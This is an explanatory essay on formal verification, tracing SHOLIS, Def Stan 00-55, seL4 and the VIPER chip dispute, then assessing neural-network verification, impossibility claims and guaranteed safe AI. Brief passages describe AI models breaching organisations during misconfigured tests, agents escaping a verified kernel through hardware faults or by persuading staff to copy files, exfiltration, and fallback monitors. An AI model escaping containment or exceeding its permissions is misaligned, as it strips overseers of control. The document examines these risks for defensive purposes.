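Code proof found about 17 faults, mostly overflows and similar errors that would occur only in very unlikely circumstances. One fault was serious, and earlier tests had missed it. While trying to prove a safety property, an engineer found a path through the program that broke a condition the proof relied on. A developer then went to the test installation and put the system into a clearly invalid state by pressing a few buttons.

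Only testing found the faults in two small but critical calculations. The calculations used fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers to a limited precision, and SPARK's proof model could not represent the rounding accurately enough. The engineers analysed them by hand instead. King and colleagues checked a sample of other faults that unit testing had found and confirmed that code proof should have found those if it had been done first.

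The order of the stages matters when reading the table. Z proof was the first verification stage, so it had the most faults left to find. Code proof scored better than unit testing even though it came after much of the testing, which makes the result more impressive, but its score rests on few faults, and perhaps less important ones. King and colleagues had not been able to analyse the severity of the faults, and they accept that 330 faults from one commercial project are too few to be conclusive. They also had no comparable project without proof, and no record of failures at sea, since SHOLIS was still awaiting evaluation for use on naval ships.

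### Where the proofs stopped

King and colleagues describe "the limit of formality" by picturing the program as a tree, with the main procedure at the top and the software that controls individual devices at the bottom. They could fully specify the middle in Z and SPARK, but not the top or the bottom.

Near the top, the scheduler combined nearly everything the system did. One procedure in the middle already had a postcondition of 315 lines, and a complete one for the scheduler would have been at least ten times as long. The team therefore proved only selected properties for the scheduler, such as the safety conditions. Treating a group of variables as a single abstract variable in proofs would have shortened these postconditions, but Chapman and Schanda say that SPARK gained this feature too late for SHOLIS.

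The device drivers at the bottom had no formal specification at all. The engineers often wrote only this:

`o! = f(x)`

Here `x` is the state of the system, `o!` is the driver's output, and `f` is a function that nobody defined further. Naming it let the engineers complete the proofs above it and record exactly what they assumed about the driver. If a driver sent the wrong characters to the display, those proofs would still be valid, but the crew would see the wrong information.

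A compiler then had to translate the SPARK code into instructions for the processor. Praxis chose a commercial Ada compiler that had been in use for years, but still found a bug in its optimiser, the part that makes programs faster. The engineers switched the optimiser off. To recover the lost speed, they also switched off the checks that Ada normally makes while a program runs, and relied on their proofs that those checks could never fail. The compiler also once allocated memory in a way that Ada allowed but that went against SPARK's principles. An engineer who could read the compiled code wrote a script to look for such cases.

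The functional proofs did not cover speed. The team estimated the longest possible running time by counting statements and assuming that a fixed number ran per second, then backed up this crude estimate with tests. They also had to reject a programming style that made proofs easier, because it used too much time and memory.

SHOLIS was well suited to proof. It ran as a single process on one processor (apart from duplicate hardware), with no operating system or bought-in software libraries. King and colleagues believe they would have achieved less on a heavily distributed system, in which many computers share the work. Praxis later built iFACTS, an air traffic control system with about 250,000 lines of code. Its proofs showed that the software would not crash but did not cover functional correctness.

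### A missile range in the Hebrides

Besides SHOLIS, the early projects under the standards included a new computer system for the Royal Artillery's missile range on South Uist, in the Outer Hebrides. *Safety Aspects of Hebrides Artillery Range Computer & Communications System Update*, by Abate, Wilkinson and Richardson, describes the project for the Ordnance Board, which advised the Ministry on weapon safety. The system would show aircraft and ships in a danger area that stretched about 160 miles into the Atlantic, so that a safety officer could prevent a launch or end a missile's flight.

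The contractors worked to a draft of the standards, with proposed changes, but the project's own safety policy took precedence. If any process turned out to be safety-critical, they were to follow the "spirit" of the standards, which caused "some heartache" later. The Ministry hoped to avoid having a safety-critical system by leaving every decision to the safety officer. If the screens went blank, the officer would stop the firing. Misleading information was more dangerous, because the officer might act on it.

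The project classified risks by their severity and their probability per firing. Class B software needed a formal specification, a safe subset of Ada and static analysis to verify that the code implemented the specification. Suppliers did not have to check class C code against a formal specification. For the most severe accidents, the boundary between the two classes was a probability of one in 100 million per firing. At 1,000 firings a year, that is one accident in 100,000 years, which is far too rare to measure. The Ordnance Board had set the probability scale partly by "technical judgement", and whether software needed formal verification could depend on which side of the boundary an estimate fell.

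Abate and colleagues wrote their account before the contractors had built the software and report no proofs, so it offers little evidence about whether suppliers could meet the technical demands. It does show how much of the mandate a project could negotiate away before anyone had written a specification.

### Whether the suppliers were right

SHOLIS shows that a supplier could do what the standard required. Its supplier specified a real safety-critical system formally, proved important properties of the specification and code, and spent less effort on proof than on unit testing, even though mid-1990s computers made the work miserable. The proofs also exposed faults that formal reviews and tests had missed.

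The objection that most suppliers could not meet the mandate is much harder to dismiss. Praxis had its own programming language and tools, engineers who had used formal methods for years, and a system simple enough to keep the mathematics manageable. Even then, it left the Z proofs partly informal and proved only selected properties of the top-level code. The suppliers were wrong if they meant the mandate was impossible to meet, but SHOLIS is no evidence that an ordinary contractor could have met it on a larger, distributed system.

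## Whether the methods are ready for advanced AI

Praxis could prove so much about SHOLIS because its engineers wrote the software with proof in mind. A neural network is trained rather than written line by line. A training program adjusts the network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it computes, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The trained network lacks two things that a proof in the style of Def Stan 00-55 depends on.

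Formal methods require a written specification. The rule for the wind alarm existed before the program, but developers often train a network because nobody can write the rule down. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from an AI safety conference with more than 100 participants, gives the example of a physicist who could program a method she had discovered for steering a rocket, but not the method her brain uses to recognise her mother.

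The other is a structure that mirrors the specification. SHOLIS consisted of procedures with their own preconditions and postconditions, so the tools could break the proof into many separate verification conditions. A network is arithmetic, so Hoare's method applies to it in principle. But its internal units have no postconditions of their own. Even with a specification for the whole network, no engineer could say which part of it a given unit should fulfil, so the proof becomes one enormous condition with no obvious place to divide it.

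### Bounding the outputs

Researchers work around the missing specification by proving a much narrower property. They choose a set of inputs, such as every image that differs only slightly from a given photograph of a stop sign, and a condition on the output, such as that the network still classifies the image as a stop sign. A verification tool then computes a range guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce from those inputs. If the whole range meets the condition, the tool has proved the property for every input in the set.

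The difficulty is that the range may be much too wide. Take a network with one input `x`, which lies between 0 and 1, and two identical hidden units:

`h₁ = max(0, x)`, `h₂ = max(0, x)`, `y = h₁ − h₂`

The `max` operation, known as ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Since `x` is never negative here, both units equal `x` and the output `y` is always 0. If someone wants to prove that `y` never exceeds 0.5, the simplest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity. Both units lie in [0, 1], so the method bounds `y` between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1, which is too loose to prove the claim, even though it is true. The bounds are loose because interval arithmetic ignores that both units depend on the same `x`, so it allows for one being 1 while the other is 0.

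The error can stop a correct tool from proving a true claim, but it can't make the tool prove a false one. Dividing up the input reduces the error. If `x` lies in [0, 0.5], the difference lies in [−0.5, 0.5], and the same holds for the other half, so two cases are enough to prove the claim. In general, `k` equal pieces narrow the range to [−1/k, 1/k]. This takes little computation with one input, but cutting each of five inputs into ten pieces produces 100,000 cases, and even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs.

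A better method tracks what the units have in common. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a widely used one, the zonotope, which represents a set as a centre plus movements in fixed directions, each scaled by a number between −1 and 1. In the example, `x` becomes 0.5 + 0.5ε, where ε is such a number. Both hidden units also equal 0.5 + 0.5ε, so subtracting one from the other gives exactly 0.

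Zonotopes become less precise when a unit's input can be either positive or negative. Suppose a unit receives a number `z` between −1 and 1. It outputs `z` if `z` is positive and 0 otherwise, and no single straight line describes both cases. The tool has to allow a margin of error, for instance by treating the output as `0.5z + 0.25`, plus or minus 0.25. These margins accumulate from layer to layer.

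The tool can remove the margin by treating `z ≥ 0` and `z ≤ 0` as separate cases, because the unit follows a straight line in each. A second undecided unit makes four cases, and `n` undecided units can require up to 2ⁿ. Fifty such units could require about 10¹⁵ cases, which would take 36 years at a million cases per second.

Tools seldom need to check every case. They split one unit at a time, recompute the range, and stop dividing a case once its range proves the claim. When the set of inputs is small, many units also stay on one side of zero and don't need splitting. But there is good reason to think no tool can always avoid an explosion in the number of cases. One set of test problems turns logic puzzles into networks, so that verifying a network means showing that its puzzle has no solution. A method that quickly verified every network would also quickly solve every puzzle of this kind,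 and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

### The networks that tools can verify

The logic puzzles come from an annual competition that compares verification tools on the same problems. In 2025, eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, there were 13 tools and 30 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table gives its results on some of the sets.

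| Network's task | Parameters | Property to prove | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying that simple control systems stay safe | 1,000–4,000 | Two safety conditions hold in every state within set bounds | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | All points in a box of encoded sentences get the same class | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Advising aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | The advice meets a rule over ranges of five inputs | 139 | 47 | 0 |
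| Predicting settings for a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | Physical limits hold to within a tolerance | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Classifying images with a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 | Slight changes to all pixels leave the class the same | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifying images with VGG-16 | 138 million | Slight changes to one or more pixels leave the class the same | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The methods have made real progress. Some of the aircraft problems originally took days to solve, and others went unsolved. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per problem. The power-grid problems are also close to what ARIA hoped to do with its gatekeeper, since they involve checking whether a network's proposed settings stay within the limits of generators and transmission lines when demand varies around a known pattern.

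VGG-16 was the largest network in the competition, and that set of problems dates from 2022. Developers of the leading AI models seldom publish how large those models are, but GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, nearly 1,300 times as many as VGG-16. The VGG-16 result is also more limited than the network's size suggests. The tools proved 18 statements, each about small changes to one particular picture, and nothing about how the network classifies other pictures.

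Most frontier models are transformers, which compute how much each part of the input should influence every other part. This involves multiplying quantities that all depend on the input and applying functions that curve everywhere. Splitting such a function into cases narrows the margin but, unlike for ReLU, never removes it. The transformer problems therefore use networks with only two or three layers and one standard component replaced. GPT-3 is more than two million times as large as either network.

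The winner's 123 proofs out of 200 understate what tools can do with these small transformers, because the set left out images that a simple method could already handle. Another tool, Act, finished tenth overall but reported proofs for all 200. That may be a breakthrough, but there are reasons to doubt it. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so they can penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. The people who set these problems had removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the set may not expose tools that report false proofs. Act also had ten incorrect results or missing counterexamples elsewhere in the competition.

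The winner had one such error, and seven other tools had them to varying degrees. The tools do not yet have to produce a proof that someone else can check, although the organisers hope to require this eventually. Many of them also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although real computers round numbers. Praxis met the same problem on SHOLIS. A regulator who accepted the output of one of these tools would have to trust the tool itself, without the auditable certificate that Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind.

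Better tools may arrive quickly. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months, with an AI system writing the code. It came second, settling 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. So far, this approach has produced a strong competitor on the existing problems but has not led to proofs about larger networks than before.

The evidence is thinner still for language. The sentence problems in the table are about chatbots, and include detecting whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human. But a separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the tools verify only the small network that classifies the list, not the language model. The counterexamples are also hard to interpret, because a point inside the box may not correspond to any sentence a person could type. Researchers are at least working on larger models. Ladner and colleagues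 cite a 2026 paper on ZonoGPT, a method aimed at large GPT models. But nothing in the competition comes close to proving a statement such as "no prompt can make this model explain how to produce a nerve agent", which covers every possible input and has no formula for the forbidden outputs.

### Proofs about the software around a model

The record for conventional software is much stronger. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system and controls what each program may do with the memory and the processor. In 2009 its developers completed a machine-checked proof that about 8,700 lines of C do what their specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years, roughly 11 for the kernel and the rest for reusable tools and methods.

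The seL4 proof took far more work than the SHOLIS proofs, but the SHOLIS proofs covered less and did not have to deal with pointers, which a kernel written in C needs. At seL4's rate of 11 person-years per 8,700 lines, verifying ten million lines of code would take more than 12,000 person-years. Anyone who wants to prove properties of the software that runs advanced AI must therefore choose small components or have AI write most of the proofs, as Google DeepMind did for Signal's encryption.

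The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the kernel's boot code and about 600 lines of assembly language were all correct. If those assumptions hold, a program that the kernel confines to one part of memory cannot read another part, however capable the program is. This makes such a kernel attractive for containing an AI agent, because the proof does not depend on understanding the agent. An agent could still escape through a hardware fault, which the proof assumes will not happen, or by persuading an employee to copy files for it, which the proof does not cover.

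Security specialists have begun to ask for this kind of work. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth among its ten most important priorities. The aim is to build provable mechanisms that stop an AI system from taking specific dangerous actions, such as copying data or a model out without permission (exfiltration). The paper argues that AI agents may act against the systems that host them, and that ordinary security measures may not be enough to stop an attacker already inside.

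Formal verification could apply to two other priorities on the list: detailed permissions for AI agents, ranked third, and a tamper-resistant hardware module to protect a model's parameters, ranked eighth. Both involve fairly small mechanisms with rules that people can write down.

The ranking records what a small group of experts considered important, which is weaker evidence than a finished proof. Gekker and colleagues, one of whom co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing AI agents, disclose that the recommendation on formal verification could expand the company's market. They had the paper reviewed by people who knew of the conflict.

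### Two claimed limits

Two recent single-author preprints argue, in different ways, that it is mathematically impossible for better tools to close the gap for advanced AI.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, starts from a measure of how hard a string of symbols is to describe. This measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that prints the string. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the list of results will print it.

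Hasan represents a single use of an AI system as a string `x`, which contains the input, the output and the policy that the output must follow. `P(x)` means that the output complies, and `K(x)` is the complexity of `x`. The verifier works in one fixed formal theory, which proves only true statements and whose proofs a program can list. Hasan also assumes that, for infinitely many lengths, compliant strings make up at least some fixed positive fraction of all strings of that length. This implies that some compliant strings are extremely complex.

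The theorem says that once `n` is large enough, the theory cannot prove any statement of this form:

`P(x) and K(x) > n`

If a formal system could prove a statement of the form `K(x) > n` for some large `n`, a program could search through the system's proofs until it found one of such a statement, then print the `x` in it. The program would need only some fixed instructions and the number `n`, which takes about log n symbols to write. For large `n`, the program would be much shorter than `n` symbols, so `x` would have a short description, which contradicts `K(x) > n`. The argument closely follows one that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974.

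Hasan concludes from this that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant behaviour above a certain complexity. The conclusion does not follow, because the theorem rules out proving that `x` is both compliant and complex, while a regulator needs to know only that it is compliant.

Suppose at most half of a district's chargers may be on at once, and each schedule is a string with a one for every charger that is on and a zero for every charger that is off. At least half of all strings obey the rule, and many of those have no short description, so Hasan's assumption holds. But a program can certify any compliant schedule by counting the ones. Hasan's remedy is to attach a proof to every output, which would be impossible for complex outputs if Hasan's conclusion were true.

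A similar conclusion does hold for some rules, such as one requiring a program to finish on every input. No sound verifier can certify every program that meets this rule, a limit that goes back to Alan Turing's work in the 1930s. The SHOLIS team could still argue that each of their loops would end, because they had written the loops and knew why they would.

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues mainly from computing time. The paper has four core assumptions:

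- AI systems are flexible enough to produce any pattern of yes-or-no answers on a large finite set of inputs.
- A system counts as safe only if no input at all leads to catastrophe.
- The risk of catastrophe never falls as the error rate rises.
- Society tolerates less error as systems become more powerful.

Yao then shows how to turn any logical formula into an AI system that is safe exactly when the formula is true for every combination of its variables. Checking the system is therefore at least as hard as checking the formula, which has 2ᵐ combinations if it has `m` variables. The problem is coNP-complete, which means that one counterexample proves the system unsafe, but no known method can quickly confirm in every case that there is none. This result is about the hardest cases and doesn't predict how hard a particular case will be. For example, the logic-puzzle networks in the competition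 use the same idea, with up to 100 variables each, and four tools solved all 100 of them.

Yao expects this objection and replies that worst-case analysis is appropriate because a capable AI would search for its own worst cases. That is a good reason to demand a proof that covers all inputs. But the theorem is about the worst case among systems, and the supplier chooses which system to build. A supplier who wants a certificate has no reason to build a system that hides a hard logic puzzle.

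The paper also claims that verification stays out of reach even when society accepts a small error rate, and takes one in a billion as the likely standard. Its theorem covers only tolerances below the smallest nonzero error rate the system could have. For a system with 100 yes-or-no inputs, all combinations equally likely, that rate is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. One in a billion is far above that, so the theorem does not apply. Yao wrote in June 2025 that a machine-checked version of the core theorems was still in progress.

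Both papers try to show that no verifier can handle every system. Engineers have faced stronger limits on verifying ordinary programs for decades, and they deal with them by writing programs they can verify, which is why SPARK exists. Yao accepts the same approach for AI, since the first of the paper's three paths is to limit systems to what people can feasibly check.

Neither theorem shows how much this would reduce capability, but the competition offers a few clues. Several tools settled every problem about one family of networks, including networks of up to 67 million parameters, but these networks take only two inputs and have a special structure that makes verification fast. Researchers can also train image classifiers to be easier to verify. One such classifier was right on 84% of its test images and provably kept the right answer on 66% when each pixel could change by up to 2/255 of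 full brightness. For a classifier of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255, the corresponding figures were only 57% and 35%. The stronger guarantee came with a large loss of ordinary accuracy, and these are small networks that sort pictures into ten classes.

The same trade-off affects the plan to turn what a network has learned into verified code. *The Singapore Consensus* calls this a form of capability reduction, because an AI system may be able to write verifiable code for only part of what it has learned.

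### What a law could require now

*The Singapore Consensus* concludes that current methods cannot provide strong assurance about how frontier systems behave, though further work may lead to useful techniques. Tegmark helped to coordinate the writing and Dalrymple contributed, so this judgement came not only from people who doubt provable safety. It dates from 2025, but the 2026 competition gives little reason to revise it. What a law could reasonably demand depends on which of the four objects the proof has to cover.

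A proof about the network itself is feasible if the network is small and has few inputs, and if the property to be proved is numerical. A regulator could require such a proof from the maker of a collision-avoidance system or a charging controller. No developer of frontier models could meet the same requirement, so applying it to them would amount to a ban.

A gatekeeper that checks each output is ready wherever an ordinary program can decide whether the output is acceptable, as it can when the task is counting chargers. It is not ready for judging whether a page of chemistry advice is dangerous, because the checker would probably have to be another trained network, which someone would then have to verify.

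A legal requirement for proof is realistic today for the conventional software around a model, if it applies to specified small, critical components and requires the supplier to state every assumption. Meeting it would be expensive, and proving all of a data centre's software is not yet feasible.

Methods for bounding real-world harm are the least ready. An engineer can work out a bound by hand for the charging district, because calculating the load on a transformer only takes addition. For a general-purpose assistant, nobody has a world model or a safety specification precise enough to give a verifier, so even a perfect verifier would have nothing to check.

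## Whether what can be proved covers what matters

Even if verification tools could prove any true statement that a supplier wrote down, a regulator would still need to know what the statement left out. A proof connects one written description to another, but the people who rely on a system care about the real machine, the place where it works and the harm it might do there, each of which can differ from its description.

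### Three ways a proved alarm can fail

A correct proof shows that the ship's alarm sounds exactly when `wind > limit`. The crew could still get no warning of a dangerous wind, for three different reasons.

Suppose the compiler stores each wind speed in eight binary digits but wrongly treats them as a signed number, so that 128 to 255 become −128 to −1. With the limit at 35 knots, a wind of 130 knots becomes −126, the comparison `−126 > 35` is false, and the alarm stays silent in a hurricane. The alarm works correctly up to 127 knots, so testers would notice the error only if they tried higher speeds. The proof is still correct because it is about the programmer's text, but the running system no longer matches that text.

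Engineers can narrow this gap by proving properties of the compiled program, as the Google DeepMind team did for Signal, but they then rely on the processor to work correctly, as seL4's developers also had to. Ladkin's *The Use of Formal Methods* lists other causes of the gap. For example, a developer may change the design after it has been checked, or someone may alter the microcode, the built-in instructions that determine how a processor carries out each command.

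Rounding can have a similar effect. In February 1991 an Iraqi missile killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia after a Patriot air defence system failed to track it. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), investigations pointed to an error of 0.0001% in how the software represented time. Over 100 hours of running, an error of that size adds up to 0.36 seconds, in which a ballistic missile can travel several hundred metres. A proof that treated the stored time as exact would not have revealed the problem. A proof about code alone would also not necessarily cover mistakes in setting up a system. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

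Now suppose the compiler is correct but salt has made the instrument on the mast read 3 knots low. The true wind is 37 knots, the computer receives 34, and the alarm stays silent, which is the right response to 34. This gap is between the model and the world. The designers can allow for it by assuming that the sensor is never wrong by more than 4 knots and sounding the alarm at any reading above 31. They can then prove that the alarm sounds whenever the true wind exceeds 35 knots. But the alarm no longer meets the other half of the original specification, because it may now also sound at true winds between 27 and 35 knots. The new proof also depends on the 4-knot limit, which someone has to justify by testing sensors, and it no longer applies if the instrument seizes up and reads zero.

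Finally, a helicopter could crash even if the sensor and the software both worked perfectly. The ship might turn so that a 25-knot wind blows across the hangar and creates violent turbulence over the flight deck. If nobody had listed that hazard, the alarm would stay silent, as its specification requires. The gap here is between the specification and the safe landing the crew wanted.

Ladkin recommends checking that a specification rules out every dangerous behaviour that its own language can express. Designers who did this would have to decide what should happen when the wind exactly equals the limit. But they could not describe turbulence in a language whose only terms are `alarm`, `wind` and `limit`. Ladkin's own example is a rule about when to shut a stable door, whose terms cannot be used to say that the hinge lubricant gives off poison.

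### The dispute over the VIPER chip

When the Ministry of Defence published Def Stan 00-55 in the spring of 1991, it was also defending a lawsuit over what its own researchers had proved. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment had designed a microprocessor called VIPER (Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability) for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear power stations. The designers kept it simple enough to reason about, with few instructions and a design that stopped if it detected an error. They described it at four levels of increasing detail and planned to show that each level correctly implemented the one above. Researchers at Cambridge worked on the upper levels under contract from early 1986 to late 1987.

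| Level | What it describes | Check against a higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Top | What each instruction does to the memory and the main registers | |
| Major state | The sequence of events that carries out each instruction | Complete machine-checked proof |
| Block | Units such as the instruction decoder and the arithmetic unit, and their connections | Proof begun, but final comparison unfinished |
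| Gate | The logic circuit | Simulation with a method meant to cover every case |

The marketing went further, with one brochure advertising "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it" and another claiming that the gate-level design had a proof. MacKenzie reports that *New Scientist* called VIPER "the mathematically perfect chip".

Avra Cohn, who had done the Cambridge proofs, disagreed publicly. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, she argued that nobody can prove anything about a chip itself, because logic applies only to a description of it. She said the same of the designers' intentions, which exist only in people's minds until someone writes them down, perhaps wrongly. Cohn thought this might make the first claim merely imprecise, but that the second could count as false, because she knew of no formal proof at or near the gate level.

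Even the completed proof, which is the subject of Cohn's *A Proof of Correctness of the Viper Microprocessor*, established less than it might seem to. It compared the top two levels, and both used the same expression for the arithmetic unit. In simplified form, the top level might describe an instruction like this:

`a := f(a, m)`

Here `a` is a register, `m` is a value from memory, and `f` is the arithmetic. The major-state level fetches the value first:

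`t := m`, then `a := f(a, t)`

The two always give the same result, whatever `f` does, so the proof would still hold if `f` subtracted when it should add. Cohn concluded that this proof alone could not justify calling VIPER verified, since it did not cover the processor's core arithmetic.

The block level did include arithmetic. Cohn worked out each instruction's effect there in several million steps of machine-checked inference, but never finished comparing the results with the top level. She also had to assume that nobody reset the processor during an instruction and that the memory always responded in time. The designers had supplied the block level partly as a diagram, which she translated into logic with some guesswork. She once swapped the names of two lines in the diagram and proved plausible results about the wrong circuit until she happened to notice.

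Cohn also found small errors in both of the upper levels. These errors did not appear in the finished chips, probably because the manufacturers had worked from different documents. This undermined the proof, since with such a loose connection between model and chip, a correct model would not have ensured a correct chip.

NASA commissioned a review from a Texas company that had designed and verified its own processor. Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, found insufficient evidence that anyone had proved the gate-level design correct. They also found that the top-level specification omitted several safety-critical behaviours, including some of the ways in which the chip could stop. The specification defined addition as an operation on strings of binary digits and never connected this to ordinary numbers, so a programmer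 could not have proved that a VIPER program correctly computed a + b. Brock and Hunt still praised the Ministry's safety-conscious design.

John Kershaw, who led the project, replied in the report's foreword. He accepted that nobody could strictly claim a proof of a physical device, but said that careful informal argument, simulation and tests of actual chips made him confident in the design. In August 1989 his colleagues had repeated the low-level checks on a newer version with a better method, and confirmed everything except some circuits with too many inputs for the tool. The establishment was also paying for a second, independent gate-level design.

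By then the dispute had reached customers, including Teknis, an Australian company using VIPER in an A$12 million railway signalling project. In July 1990 *Computer Weekly* reported that Teknis was threatening to sue the Ministry and Charter Technologies, the small British firm with the commercial licence, according to the copy Windley (1990) posted in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*. Cohn's 1988 report had cautioned against careless use of the word "verification", but Charter said that nobody had shown it her findings until mid-1989. The Ministry called it a matter of interpreting words.

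Charter sold far less than it had expected and sued the Ministry for damages. While the case was pending, the defence minister Kenneth Carlisle told Parliament that nobody had found an error in VIPER's design and that the Ministry did not use the chip in any of its own safety-critical systems (Hansard, 1991). Charter went out of business before a court could hear the case. MacKenzie (2006), in *Computers and the Sociology of Mathematical Proof*, cites a message of 5 June 1991 titled "VIPER Lawsuit withdrawn", and Hansard mentions the firm's liquidators later that month. MacKenzie's *The fangs of the VIPER* (1991) treats the controversy as evidence of a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means.

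The trouble with VIPER came from how people described the work, not from a dangerous fault that the proof had missed, since the Ministry knew of no failed chip. A formal theorem includes its assumptions, but, as Cohn pointed out, advertisements can easily omit them. She wanted anyone who called a system verified to say which behaviours the proof left out, how detailed the models were and what the proof assumed. A law requiring proof of AI safety would need to put those three items on the certificate, because few of the buyers and ministers who read the summary will read the theorem.

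### How much a tighter proof gains

Cohn, who disclaimed any expertise in reliability, also guessed that the correctness of an abstract design contributed relatively little to the reliability of a real system. A simple calculation shows how this could be true even when the proof is very strong.

If harm occurs despite a certificate, at least one of three things must have happened. The system may have violated its specification even though all the assumptions held, which the proof limits to a probability of ε. An assumption may have failed, either about the machine or about the world. Or the harm may be one that the specification omits. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a rule that mathematicians call the union bound:

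`P(harm) ≤ ε + P(an assumption fails) + P(a harm the specification omits)`

Suppose ε is one in a million and the other two probabilities are 1% each, all over the same year. Their sum is about 2%. If the supplier spends heavily to make ε a thousand times smaller, the sum is still about 2%. Halving the probability that an assumption fails, perhaps just by buying a better sensor, lowers it to about 1.5%.

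The proof still has value. If the software had a 30% chance of violating its specification before anyone tried to prove it correct, the same sum would have been 32%, so the proof removed nearly all of it. Reducing ε helps until it is small compared with the other two figures, after which reducing it further makes little difference.

The 2% is also an upper limit, and the true risk could be much lower, because a sensor that fails on a calm day does no harm. But the two figures of 1% are only illustrations, and no proof can supply the real ones. Engineers can use maintenance records to estimate how often sensors fail. There are no such records for hazards that nobody has listed, and the best evidence is probably how often past accidents had causes missing from the hazard analysis.

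Extra equipment can make it less likely that an assumption fails. Dalrymple and colleagues give the standard calculation, which multiplies the failure probabilities of two components that fail independently. If each of two wind sensors has a 1% chance of reading low, and the alarm uses the higher reading, the alarm misses a dangerous wind only when both read low, which has a probability of 0.01%. But independence is itself an assumption, and ice can block both sensors at once. If one failure in ten has a shared cause like this, the probability rises tenfold to about 0.1%. Kershaw made the same point about running VIPER chips in pairs, since a mistake in their common design could make them fail together.

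A law that limited only ε would reward suppliers for improving the one number they can already make very small. Regulators would do better to ask for evidence on all three and accept that two will be estimates.

### The critics' case and the replies

Proponents of guaranteed safe AI hope to keep all three probabilities low, and critics doubt that they can do so where it matters most. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said that he likes formal verification and values a mix of approaches, but that many papers substantially over-claim. The fullest version of the critics' argument has five premises:

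1. A proof is about symbols, so a guarantee about a physical system is really a guarantee about a model of it.
2. The most serious hazards involve biology, people and society, which nobody can model precisely enough.
3. Even a good model needs detailed data about how things stand at the start, and nobody can collect it.
4. AI will not transform this kind of modelling until it is already dangerous.
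5. Someone who receives a proof cannot easily tell whether it is about the system in front of them.

The critics conclude that formal verification will not provide strong guarantees against the worst threats from AI in the near future.

Proponents accept that every guarantee is about a model, but reply that the model has to be sound, not exact. It may be vague as long as the truth always lies within what it allows. The alarm's 4-knot margin works this way. Dalrymple and colleagues include the idea in their definition, which requires world models to cover every effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to allow for more than can really happen. This is a good answer to the complaint that models are imprecise, but only evidence about the world can settle whether a particular model is sound.

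Critics argue that predicting what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Proponents would ask only whether any protein encoded in the virus's genes could get it into a human cell. If not, the virus cannot infect people, and nobody has to predict the course of a disease. A DNA synthesiser that applied this test would refuse some useful gene therapies, which proponents accept for the sake of caution.

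The narrower question is far easier to answer, though biologists would still need reliable models of how proteins interact. It also covers less, because DNA can encode a toxin or a wheat disease without encoding a virus that can infect people. Under the conservative model, a machine could therefore meet the specification perfectly and still help someone cause a disaster.

The two sides disagree less about harm to society than they seem to. Critics point out that a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone shows it out of context, so a chatbot's output could be true and still do harm. Proponents reply that they propose the method for well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains, and not for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended.

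Conservative models also help with missing data, because they can use a range in place of a value that nobody has measured. Proponents would add a monitor that switches to a simpler, more trustworthy controller if something happens that the model doesn't allow. The verifier then only needs to show that, after the AI's next few steps, the simple controller could still bring the system back to safety.

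A monitor is useful even with a real guarantee, because it can reduce the second term in the sum, the risk from failed assumptions. If it catches nine out of ten failed assumptions in time to prevent harm, that term falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the total from 2% to 1.1%. A monitor does little about a hazard nobody listed, because nobody knows what it should look for. It also needs enough warning and a safe state to fall back on.

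Critics and proponents both expected AI to become good at finding proofs, and the work on Signal's encryption supports that expectation. They disagree about whether AI will help as much with models and specifications. Critics note that human experts have spent millions of hours modelling physics and biology without coming close to what these guarantees would need, so adding many AI experts of similar ability might not be enough. Proponents expect AI to draft models and search for counterexamples while people check the results. So far, the evidence that AI can write proofs is much stronger than the evidence that it can write trustworthy models of the world.

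It is partly possible to check whether a proof matches the system in use. A cryptographic signature can show that a program is the one named in the proof, but not that a chip matches its design, and VIPER's history suggests how easily the two can differ. Proponents suggest hardware that reveals tampering, but someone would have to inspect that hardware too, so the critics are right that a certificate could not replace inspections.

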